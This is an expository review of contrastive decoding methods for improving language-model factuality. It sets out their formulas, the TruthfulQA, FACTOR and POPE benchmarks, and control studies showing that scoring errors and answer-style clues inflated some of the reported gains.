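# Replication of factuality gains from contrastive decoding across language models

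## How contrastive decoding works and what its authors first reported

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods that change how a trained language model picks each next word. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. In contrastive decoding, the program makes two predictions at every step, one from the full model and one from a weaker or less informed source. It then favors words that the full model rates far more highly than the weaker source does. These methods do not retrain the model or use an outside database.

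Contrastive decoding appeals to researchers because language models produce fluent falsehoods, called hallucinations, and the usual remedies (more training, or a search system that supplies documents) take money and effort. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a way to write more coherent text. In 2023 other groups adapted it to make answers more factual. They reported large gains, mostly on models not trained to follow instructions, and often on one multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. It is less clear whether those gains hold up on other models and tests.

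### From scores to words

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. If one token's logit is higher than another's by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, that token is twice as probable.

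A decoding method is the rule that picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that each greedy choice is only locally best, because a very good continuation may follow a token that looked slightly worse. Greedy decoding also produces repetitive text. When Li and colleagues used it with GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model, 71% of the four-token sequences were repeats.

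Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after removing the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The logits can also be divided by a temperature before the softmax. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. Sampled text is more varied, but an improbable token can lead it off topic. For questions with a right answer, researchers mostly use greedy decoding, which is the baseline a new method should beat.

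A gain from contrastive decoding on a base model may disappear in the chat model built from it, because each round of training changes the probabilities that the method contrasts. A base model has learned only to continue text and may well follow a question with another question, so testers usually put a few sample questions and answers first. LLaMA-1, which Meta released in 2023, and the older OPT and GPT-2 families are base models. An instruction-tuned model, such as the chat versions of Llama 2, is a base model trained further on examples and preferences to answer requests. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (repeated trial with rewards for success), to write out a long chain of steps before it answers. The two open-weight gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in August 2025 are reasoning models, and OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists reinforcement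 learning among the training methods.

### Contrast with a smaller model

The original form, model contrast, runs two models side by side. Li and colleagues paired a large model, which they called the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur. One pair was OPT-13B and OPT-125M, where the figures count parameters: 13 billion against 125 million. Each candidate token x gets the score

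score(x) = log p(x) − log q(x)

where p(x) is the token's probability under the large model, q(x) its probability under the small one, and log the natural logarithm. The score is zero when the two models agree about a token, and high when the large model rates it far above the small one. Small models share the faults of large ones (they repeat themselves, they wander off the topic) but to a greater degree. Subtracting the small model's prediction should therefore remove the fault and leave what only the large model has learned, which may include facts.

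Simply subtracting the small model's log probability from the large model's goes wrong in two ways, and the paper gives an example of each. First, it can score an absurd token too high. In one passage, the large model gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the log ratio was 10.6, higher than that of any sensible token. Second, it can score an easy token too low. After "unic", both models gave the ending "orn" a probability of about 99%, so the ratio was nearly 1 and its logarithm only 0.0006, lower than the score of bad continuations.

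The remedy is the plausibility constraint. A token stays in the running only if

p(x) ≥ α · (the highest p of any token)

with α between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set it to 0.1 throughout. "NetMessage" falls out at once, and where the large model is 99% sure of "orn", that token is the only survivor and wins whatever its score. Without the constraint the method is useless. MAUVE, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely a body of machine text resembles human text, fell from 0.92 to 0.01 when they removed it.

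They also tested how weak the amateur should be. Within one model family, the text got better as the size gap widened. But quality dropped when they used a trigram model, which predicts from only the last two tokens, because its errors were too unlike those of the large model to be useful. Every later version of the method has needed a reference whose errors resemble the large model's.

### Contrast with an earlier layer

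*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for decoding by contrasting layers, uses an earlier layer of the same model as the reference, so it needs no second model. A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-7B, through which the text passes in order. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and an output matrix converts the last layer's list into logits. Researchers can also apply that matrix to an earlier layer's list to get a provisional prediction, a technique known as the logit lens. DoLa uses the same formula as model contrast, with p now the final layer's probability and q an earlier layer's. It also keeps the plausibility constraint, with α also 0.1.

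The earlier layer is not fixed in advance. At every token the program compares the final layer's probabilities with those of each candidate layer and picks the layer that differs most. The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they separate:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), with m = ½ (p + q)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ m) is the sum over all tokens x of p(x) · log(p(x)/m(x)). Chuang and colleagues argue that a large change after a layer suggests that later layers added something, quite possibly a fact.

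They offer some support for this. They fed LLaMA-7B sentences with labelled names from a standard dataset and recorded which layer's prediction differed most from the last layer's. For ordinary tokens, it was layer 0, the raw word embedding, 75% of the time. For tokens in names, it was layer 0 only 36% of the time and one of the higher layers more than half the time. So the model's prediction does tend to settle later when the next token is part of a name, though the test covered names rather than facts.

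Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Washington State. The right answer is Olympia, and the most common wrong answer is Seattle, the state's largest city. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Final layer p | Earlier layer q | p/q | log(p/q) | p at least 0.05? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.22 | yes |
| Olympia | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 | 1.79 | yes |
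| Tacoma | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | 3.69 | no |

Greedy decoding outputs Seattle. To apply the contrast, the program first selects the earlier layer that diverges most from the final layer. If one candidate layer gives Seattle 0.40 and Olympia 0.05, its divergence is about 0.095 (treating all other tokens as one). A later candidate that gives them 0.48 and 0.25 has a divergence of about 0.004, so the program selects the first candidate. The plausibility constraint then removes tokens whose final-layer probability is below 0.05, a tenth of the highest probability, 0.50. This excludes Tacoma despite its very large ratio. Seattle scores 0.22 and Olympia 1.79. A softmax over these scores gives Seattle a probability of 0.17 and Olympia 0.83, so the program outputs Olympia.

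Small changes to the numbers would undo this result. If the earlier layer had already given Olympia 0.25, its ratio would be 1.2 against Seattle's 1.25, and the wrong answer would win. With α at 0.7, the threshold would be 0.35 and Olympia would be excluded from the comparison. The method favours the token whose probability grew by the largest factor between the two layers, so a misconception that forms in the upper layers gets the same boost as a fact. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct misinformation that a model learned in training.

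Chuang and colleagues also used validation data to choose a range of candidate layers, which they called a bucket, separately for each task. LLaMA-7B had two buckets, layers 0 to 15 and layers 16 to 31, and the 65B model had four.

### SLED, a gentler use of the layers

Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED* (short for self logits evolution decoding), objected to the reliance on a single layer. If picking the most divergent layer were sound, a wider choice of layers should help, yet DoLa did worse on LLaMA-2-7B when it could choose among all the layers than when it had only the lower half. SLED uses every earlier layer. For each one it takes the difference between that layer's logits and the final logits, and asks of each leading token whether the logits moved in the direction they would have to move if that token were the correct answer. Cosine similarity, a measure of how closely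 two directions agree, supplies a weight for each token. Averaging the weights over all the layers gives an estimate m(x) of what the next token should be. SLED then adjusts the final logits instead of replacing them:

new logit(x) = old logit(x) − rate · (p(x) − m(x))

at a temperature of 1. Only the k most probable tokens take part. Since p and m both lie between 0 and 1, a rate of 1 can move no logit by more than 1. Take the Seattle example again, where the two logits differ by 0.51, and suppose the layers yield weights of 0.2 for Seattle and 0.7 for Olympia. At a rate of 1, Seattle loses 0.3 and Olympia gains 0.4, which is just enough to swap them. At a rate of 0.5 Seattle keeps its lead. The final layer's opinion counts for much more here than in DoLa, where only the ratio matters once a token has passed the threshold.

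### Contrast with and without a document

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, aimed at a different fault. A model may receive a document and still answer from what it absorbed in training. In their example the document lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, and LLaMA still answers "Two". Their method, context-aware decoding, runs one model twice, once with the document in the prompt and once without it:

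new logit(x) = (1 + β) · logit with the document − β · logit without it

In terms of probabilities, this is p(x) · (p(x)/q(x))^β, where p comes from the run with the document and q from the run without it. The ratio is the same as in model contrast and layer contrast, except for the choice of reference q. Shi and colleagues call the weight α, which is also the symbol for the plausibility threshold in the other two methods. At β = 0 the distribution is just p. As β grows, the ranking of tokens approaches the ranking by the plain log ratio. Model contrast and layer contrast use that log ratio from the start, which is one reason they need a plausibility constraint.

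The methods also have different goals. Contrasting models or layers is meant to bring the answer closer to the truth, while context contrast is meant to bring it closer to the document, even when the document is wrong. This second goal is called context-faithfulness, and a model scores well on tests of it by repeating a falsehood planted in the text.

### Two tests of factuality

Most of the early evidence on factuality comes from two benchmarks, and on both a model can earn a score without writing a word.

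*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) introduced a set of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Some people answer these questions wrongly, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The questions target "imitative falsehoods", which a model produces because they are common in its training text. Lin et al. arrived at 437 of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3, which was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and discarding those it answered correctly every time. They wrote the other 380 without this check. The benchmark therefore measures one narrow weakness and is best matched to models from 2021. The best of those tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access, and larger models generally did worse.

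In the multiple-choice version, the tester supplies fixed true and false answers, and the model only assigns probabilities to each answer's tokens. Three scores are calculated from these probabilities. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true answer gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2, the score Lin and colleagues defined, is the share of the total probability of all the listed answers that falls on true ones. MC3 is the share of true answers that individually beat every false answer. For example, a question with two true answers at 0.06 and 0.01 and two false ones at 0.02 and 0.01 scores 1 on MC1, 0.7 on MC2 and 0.5 on MC3. MC2 can rise a lot while the model's top answer stays the same, whereas MC1 changes only when the top answer does. *Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example question that asks what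 colour chartreuse is, where the model has to rate "a shade between yellow and green" above magenta and two versions of pink.

In another version of the benchmark, the model writes its own answers. Human judges, or a version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues trained to predict their judgments with 90 to 96% accuracy, mark whether each answer is true and whether it is informative. Researchers report the share of answers that are both, because "I have no comment" counts as true without being informative. Lin and colleagues did not tune their prompts or parameters on any of the benchmark's questions, and they recommended that others use the same settings.

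FACTOR tests longer text. Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, took a real passage, kept one sentence as the true continuation, and had an OpenAI model write three altered versions that contradict it. In one example, the true sentence says a man became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985, while altered versions change the year to 1987 or say he declined the post. A model passes if it gives the true sentence the highest average log-probability per token, so length alone gives a sentence no advantage. The Wikipedia set has 2,994 examples, the news set 1,036 and an expert question set 236. Guessing would score 25%. The best model they tested reached 58% on the Wikipedia set, and none of the models had more than 66 billion parameters. They also had people check 1,200 generated completions and found that a model with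 a higher FACTOR score wrote more accurate text than one with a lower score, which is more validation than most multiple-choice tests get.

### The first results

Li and colleagues did not measure factuality, although later papers cite their method as the ancestor of factual decoding. They had large models continue the first 32 words of news reports, Wikipedia articles and stories, and human raters compared the results with sampled text. The raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. The closest the paper comes to a factual claim is an example in which contrastive decoding selects the correct "1961" even though its probability was only 0.1.

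Context contrast produced large gains on base models. Shi and colleagues tested it on question answering with a doctored document, in which a random name replaces the correct answer and the model should repeat the replacement. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time under greedy decoding and 37.7% with the contrast. All six base models they tried, from the OPT, GPT-Neo and LLaMA families, gained between 14 and 28 points. The two instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models started above 70% and gained 2 and 4 points. With the original documents and real answers, the FLAN models lost 1.5 and 3 points, while every base model gained. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to FLAN's training data, which included that dataset. That may be right, but a simpler explanation also fits, which is that the instruction-tuned models already used the document and there was little left to correct. Summaries of news articles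 followed the same pattern. LLaMA-30B's score on an automatic check of factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8, and the larger FLAN model's rose from 90.4 to 93.1. The weight β was 0.5 for summaries and 1 for the conflict tests, and 0.5 helped everywhere.

The main evidence that contrasting makes a model more truthful about the world comes from DoLa. Chuang and colleagues tested it on the four sizes of LLaMA-1, all base models. They compared it with ordinary decoding, with model contrast (LLaMA-7B as the amateur), and, at the smallest size, with a method that shifts the model's internal activations in directions learned from TruthfulQA labels. Each cell below gives the score in percent under ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

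| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia | True and informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
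| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

DoLa is best known for gains of 13 to 23 points on MC2 and 12 to 17 points on true and informative answers. Its gains on MC1 were much smaller at most model sizes. The 7B model gained 6.6 points, or about 54 of the 817 questions, but the 13B model gained about five questions, the 65B model gained two or three, and the 33B model's score fell. Chuang and colleagues attribute the fall to MC1 being an all-or-nothing score that fluctuates more. That is a reasonable explanation for the 33B result, but the 13B and 65B models also barely improved. At these three sizes, the model's top choice hardly changed, while much of its probability moved from false answers to true ones. The gap between the MC1 and MC2 results is partly due to a scoring choice that lets longer answers accumulate more points.

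FACTOR's scoring does not have that weakness, and the gains on it are real but modest. On its Wikipedia set, they shrink as models get larger, from 3.6 points at 7B and 13B to 0.8 at 33B and 0.2 at 65B. The 65B gain is about six examples out of 2,994. On its news set, the gain stayed between 1.4 and 3.7 points.

In the written answers at 7B, greedy decoding rarely refused (2.9% of answers), so the rise in truthful answers from 30.4% to 42.1% with DoLa was a real gain in truthfulness. At 33B, the greedy model replied "I have no comment" 38% of the time, which counts as true but uninformative. DoLa cut these refusals to 8%. The share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but far more answers had some content, and the combined score rose by 17 points, the largest gain of the four. Users may well prefer the 33B model with DoLa, but its improvement is different from the one at 7B, and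 a prompt that discouraged refusals might have achieved part of it.

Chuang and colleagues took DoLa's plausibility threshold of 0.1 from Li and colleagues and its penalty on repeated tokens from other earlier work, but they had to choose the range of candidate layers themselves. For TruthfulQA, they split the questions in two, chose the range by MC3 on one half and tested on the other. For FACTOR, the news and Wikipedia sets served as each other's validation data. No question helped choose its own setting, and both halves always led to the same range. But the procedure departs from the advice of Lin and colleagues, because some TruthfulQA questions decided how the model would answer the rest. The highest layers worked best on TruthfulQA at every model size, and the lowest worked best on FACTOR. Chuang and colleagues think short answers full of facts benefit from a late layer, and long sentences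 full of ordinary words from an early one. Someone running DoLa on an open question has no validation set and has to guess the range. For their own chatbot test, Chuang and colleagues used the range that had worked best on school mathematics problems.

Zhang and colleagues tested SLED on a wider set of fourteen base and instruction-tuned models: six from Llama 2, four from Llama 3, two from Google's Gemma family and two versions of Mixtral. Compared with ordinary decoding, SLED improved every model's score, by 2 to 9 points on FACTOR's Wikipedia set and by 0.5 to 3.8 points on MC1. A score near one third on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so many of the MC1 gains would mean little individually, but their consistent direction is some evidence of an improvement. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by 10 to 29 points on the Llama 2 models, partly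 because refusals fell again, from 37% to 13% at 70B.

SLED has two settings, the rate and the number of tokens k, which were chosen using about 5% of the data. The choice affects the scores. On a small part of FACTOR, LLaMA-2-13B scored 57 with greedy decoding. With k at 10, SLED scored between 64 and 68 over a wide range of rates. With k at 5, it mostly scored below greedy decoding, and at the highest rate tried, 10, it did so at every k. SLED is also slower. For the 70B model, each token took 138 milliseconds with the smallest k, against 83 for greedy decoding. The overhead looks negligible only when SLED is compared with a version of DoLa that also reads all the layers.

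Zhang and colleagues have since moved SLED to newer models, and the abstract of their August 2025 revision lists Gemma, Qwen, Mixtral and gpt-oss. The abstract no longer describes the improvement as "up to 20%", as it did in 2024. A month after the revision, Zhang's co-authors Rashtchian and Juan wrote for Google Research that the largest gain was 16%, on two difficult datasets.

All of these figures come from people testing their own method, and they leave open whether the gains hold across model families, model sizes, instruction tuning and benchmarks. Outside LLaMA, Chuang and colleagues tested MosaicML's MPT-7B, where true and informative answers rose from 26.6% to 46.0%, and GPT-2 Medium, where the FACTOR news score fell from 41.0 to 22.2. They blamed GPT-2's small size, saying it had too little factual knowledge for its layers to differ in. Their Wikipedia figures suggest that the gain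 also fades in the largest models. DoLa's first results came entirely from base models, and context contrast helped instruction-tuned models far less than the others. The biggest gains appeared on TruthfulQA, whose creators chose questions to trip up one model from 2020, and gains on FACTOR were much smaller.

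## Control experiments on scoring and baselines

A benchmark score can rise for reasons unrelated to the contrast. Testers may score the new method by a more generous rule than the baseline, or the method may push the model towards a style of answer that scores well on the benchmark. A control experiment removes the contrast and keeps everything else the same. If the score still rises, the contrast did not cause the rise. Researchers have run such controls on DoLa's multiple-choice results, and more extensively on related methods for models that take images as input.

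### How longer answers won

The standard way to score a fixed answer on TruthfulQA is to add up the log probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Log probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.

DoLa scores a token by log(p/q), where p is the token's probability at the final layer and q is its probability at an earlier layer. This score is not a log-probability, because it is positive whenever p exceeds q and has no upper limit. To turn these scores into log-probabilities, the tester has to apply a softmax at each position and take the logarithm. Skipping the softmax doesn't affect greedy decoding, because the softmax never changes which token ranks first, but it does matter when the tester adds up scores over a whole answer.

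Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that Chuang and colleagues had summed DoLa's raw contrast scores as if they were log-probabilities, while the baseline used actual log-probabilities. The raw scores were positive, so each extra token raised an answer's total. This created a length bias toward longer answers, the opposite of the usual bias toward shorter ones.

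As an invented example, suppose a question has one wrong answer of four tokens, each with a contrast score of 2, and one right answer of eight tokens, each with a contrast score of 1.5. At each position, the softmax subtracts the same amount from every score (the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each score). Suppose this amount is always 2.5.

| Answer | Tokens | Raw score per token | Raw total | Log-probability per token | Total log-probability |
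| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 4 | 2 | 8 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Right | 8 | 1.5 | 12 | −1 | −8 |

The contrast favours the wrong answer per token, but the right answer has the higher raw total, 12 to 8, because it has twice as many tokens. The log-probabilities in the last column put the wrong answer ahead. This is partly because it is shorter, but it would also win on a per-token average, which is how FACTOR scores its sentences.

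MC2 exaggerates the mistake because it converts the totals back from logarithms before computing the share that falls on true answers. The right answer's share is e¹² / (e¹² + e⁸), or 98%, with the raw totals, but about 0.2% with the log-probabilities. The mistake alone can therefore raise a method's score on a question from almost no credit to almost full credit.

### A constant in place of the contrast

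If answer length explains the gain, then adding any positive amount to every token's score should also produce a gain. Da Silva and colleagues tested this without using the earlier layers. They took the model's ordinary final logits, subtracted the smallest so that none was negative, added a constant to each, and summed the results over the answer without a softmax. A softmax would have cancelled out the constant, but without one, an eight-token answer gets eight times the constant and a four-token answer gets four times. They found that a constant of 20 raised the scores most.

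They ran this control on ten models from seven families, including Mistral, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen 2, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Each cell gives the score in percent under ordinary scoring, then with the constant.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 25.7 → 31.8 | 40.6 → 61.5 | 19.2 → 30.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 28.5 → 33.5 | 43.4 → 61.8 | 20.8 → 30.6 |
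| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 → 34.3 | 48.8 → 64.9 | 23.9 → 32.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 22.5 → 30.2 | 37.2 → 58.3 | 17.9 → 27.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 → 36.2 | 48.1 → 64.3 | 23.9 → 32.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 35.5 → 38.3 | 49.4 → 66.2 | 28.4 → 34.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 25.1 → 34.4 | 39.6 → 51.9 | 18.8 → 25.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.0 → 33.4 | 52.4 → 61.8 | 25.3 → 30.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.8 → 35.1 | 58.2 → 64.8 | 29.2 → 32.9 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44.2 → 40.4 | 62.6 → 68.0 | 32.7 → 35.3 |

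A constant that carries no information about any question raised MC2 by 5 to 21 points and also raised MC3 on every model. When Da Silva and colleagues repeated DoLa on LLaMA-7B with the original scoring, they got 31.6, 61.8 and 30.1 on the three measures, all within 0.3 points of the constant's scores.

MC1 rose on the seven smaller models and fell on the three large ones. The larger models already put the right answer first more often, so a push towards longer answers probably makes more of their choices wrong than it corrects. Chuang and colleagues also reported a big rise on MC2 and little or no rise on MC1 for DoLa on the 13B, 33B and 65B versions of LLaMA-1. Da Silva and colleagues did not re-score those three models, so it is unknown how much of the MC2 gain would remain after re-scoring, but the similar pattern is a reason to expect a large loss.

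The table's Qwen 2 7B baselines appear to have been copied by mistake, since they match, to four decimal places, the scores that another table in the same paper lists for DoLa. The paper's main results give that model baselines of 39% on MC1 and 58% on MC2. Against those baselines, the constant still adds 8 points on MC2 but nothing on MC1.

### What is left of the LLaMA-7B gain

With the softmax in place, DoLa still improved LLaMA-7B's scores. MC1 rose from 25.7% to 31.8%, about what Chuang and colleagues had reported. MC2 rose from 40.6% to 52.0%, about half the gain they had reported, which took it to 63.8%. MC3 rose from 19.2% to 28.0%, where they had reported 32.1%. On the news set of FACTOR, the score rose from 58.5% to 62.5%, as good as the published result.

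The surviving TruthfulQA gain depends heavily on the plausibility threshold, α. Da Silva and colleagues tried several ranges of candidate layers and several thresholds, then reported the combination with the highest MC1 on the same questions, which favors DoLa. For LLaMA-7B, the best threshold was α = 0, which turns the plausibility constraint off. At the usual α = 0.1, most of the gain disappeared. MC1 was 25.5%, slightly below the baseline, while MC2 was 44.1% and MC3 was 19.3%.

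A likely reason is that the model cannot choose its tokens when it scores a fixed answer. The constraint gives any token below the threshold a score of minus infinity, so one unexpected word can ruin the score of a true answer. DoLa without the constraint is probably unusable for generating text, given how badly model contrast did without it. On FACTOR, however, the gain appeared at α = 0.1 and almost vanished at 0. No single threshold gave LLaMA-7B both gains.

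The scoring mistake could not have affected the answers that models wrote themselves, so Chuang and colleagues' other large gain on TruthfulQA, the rise in true and informative answers, stands for now. Da Silva and colleagues did not re-run that test because it relies on a GPT-3 judge that OpenAI no longer offers.

### Clues in TruthfulQA's own answers

The constant helps on TruthfulQA because the true answers tend to be a little longer than the false ones. The same mistake would have hurt on a benchmark where the false answers were longer, such as HaluEval QA, a set of true and hallucinated answers. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hallucinated answers in HaluEval QA average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

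Length is only one of several clues that let a program do well on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions without knowing any facts. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, reported that a simple decision tree could in theory answer 79.6% of them correctly without seeing the questions. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, who worked on the analysis with Mark Kurzeja.) The tree rules out options that imply one another, such as a song being about smoking weed and about smoking marijuana, since only one option can be correct. It also favours the option least like the others, because the writers of the benchmark often included several versions of the same falsehood. In a working version, a language model that saw only the options got about two thirds right.

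Neither of Turner's tricks can explain DoLa's scores. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025), a reply to Turner co-written by two of the benchmark's creators, describes two ways of running the test. In the original procedure, the tester feeds each answer to the model separately and compares the log-probabilities. Many testers now show the model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. DoLa's scores come from the original procedure, in which the model never sees the options together and so cannot look for the odd one out.

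The reply also introduced a new version with two options per question, one true and one false, chosen to be similar in format and length where possible. Models performed much the same on the old and new versions, and Evans and colleagues concluded that the older results were probably valid. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* also offers a weaker argument, that the extra options did not seem to help models find the right answer because nearly all models did better with two. Scores would have risen anyway, since a model that guesses gets half of the two-option questions right and only about a fifth of the older ones, which had four or five false options each.

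The two-option version also contains clues to the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the answers to half of the questions and tested it on the rest. It chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the questions. That figure reflects knowledge as well as stylistic clues, because a language model may recognise "the Earth is flat" as false whatever the question was. Chandak and colleagues also note that a model does not necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

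Namjoo and colleagues tested whether true answers could be identified without factual knowledge. They gave a simple statistical classifier only six features of each answer, such as its word count, its number of negations and how much it hedges. It picked out true answers 68.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Negation mattered most. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. Removing the negation count cut the classifier's accuracy to 62.5%, while removing the word count lowered it by only half a point, so the attempt to match lengths seems to have worked fairly well.

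Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark about misconceptions will naturally have many true answers that begin with "no". The pattern still matters for decoding methods because each of these six features is a property of a single answer, so a method can benefit from them even when the tester scores every answer separately. A method that raised the probability of negative or hedged wording on every question would score higher on TruthfulQA without making the model better informed. Nobody has shown that DoLa does this, and the study of surface features did not test decoding methods.

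Namjoo and colleagues removed the answer pairs with the strongest clues to the correct answer and kept 476 of the 790, on which their classifier gets only 52.2% right. The reduced set ranks fourteen models in much the same order as the full one (rank correlation 0.915), so the clues may not have distorted comparisons between models very much. The clues could matter more when comparing a model with itself under two decoding methods, because its knowledge is the same in both cases and a change of style could account for the whole difference in scores.

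### The same controls on image models

The most thorough controls come from work on models that take images as well as text. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture, and several contrastive methods aim to prevent this. The best known, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model on the picture and on a noisy copy of it, then combines the two sets of logits with the same formula as context contrast. These methods are commonly tested on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", for which the right answer is "yes" exactly half the time.

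Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, showed that VCD mostly makes a model answer "yes" more often. In one part of POPE, LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "yes" to 39% of the questions with greedy decoding and 46% with VCD, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. In another part, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 54% to 63%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Yin and colleagues then tried two crude substitutes for VCD on the larger 13B model, in the first part, where "yes" answers were too rare. Greedy decoding scored 86.7% and VCD 89.2%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt scored 90.2%, and switching to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close scored 90.0%.

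They also found that the plausibility constraint, which VCD shares with DoLa and model contrast, raises accuracy on its own when answers are sampled, as they are in many studies of image models. In one example the model gives the right answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so greedy decoding is always right and sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With a threshold of 0.1, the constraint removes everything below 9.1% (0.1 × 91.2%), including "yes", so sampling always gives the same answer as greedy decoding. Across nine combinations of model and question set, adding only the constraint to sampling raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while the full VCD method raised it by 1.3 to 2.8.

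Yin and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding does not meaningfully reduce hallucination. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because VCD beat the constraint alone in all nine comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. However, VCD's bias towards "yes" could explain these margins.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, replaced the contrast with unstructured values. On POPE, they added the same constant to the "yes" side of every question. The best constant scored 86.9%, against 85.5% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods they tried. They chose it by testing many constants on the same questions, which gave it an advantage, but a constant contains no information about the images.

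A control experiment on written captions replaced VCD's adjustments with random noise of the same average and spread. The share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's captions that named an absent object was 57.4% with plain sampling, 57.2% with VCD, 53.4% with sampling plus the constraint, 51.4% with the noise and 50.0% with greedy decoding. VCD was therefore only 0.2 percentage points better than plain sampling and 7.2 points worse than greedy decoding, the simplest baseline. Greedy decoding also did best on the two other models.

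*CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that some contrasts do improve accuracy, using a test that avoids both the pull towards "yes" and the constraint. The model chooses from five named objects, and the researchers read the logits before the constraint removes anything. They then check whether the contrast widens the gap between the objects that are in the picture and those that are not. VCD widened this gap on only 42% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Self-introspective decoding and AvisC, which build their reference inside the model by altering how it handles parts of the image, reached 81.5% and 83.1%. Both beat the baseline on all four models in the study.

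Bendre and colleagues found that self-introspective decoding pushed answers towards "yes" whether or not "yes" was right. The two results are compatible, because a general push towards "yes" makes no difference when the options are a dog, a chair and a bicycle. The method may carry some information about which object is present, which yes-or-no questions may hide. Chen and colleagues also found that the method corrected 288 wrong answers and made 81 right ones wrong, while VCD corrected 62 and made 100 wrong.

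### What a fair test needs

Anyone who scores fixed answers should first use a softmax to turn the contrast scores into proper log-probabilities. This includes tests of text models, where Da Silva and colleagues found that this step had been missed. An easy check is to add 20 to every raw score, which changes nothing if the tester has applied the softmax. Averaging over tokens, as FACTOR does, reduces the remaining advantage of short answers but does not replace the softmax. On TruthfulQA, testers could also repeat the test on answers whose style does not reveal whether they are true.

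The baseline should be greedy decoding. The experiments in which the plausibility constraint accounted for much of the gain all used image models, but the constraint works the same way in a text model when its answers are sampled. DoLa's main results avoid this problem because Chuang and colleagues compared its written answers with greedy ones. Li and colleagues' coherence ratings are more open to it because they came from a comparison with sampled text.

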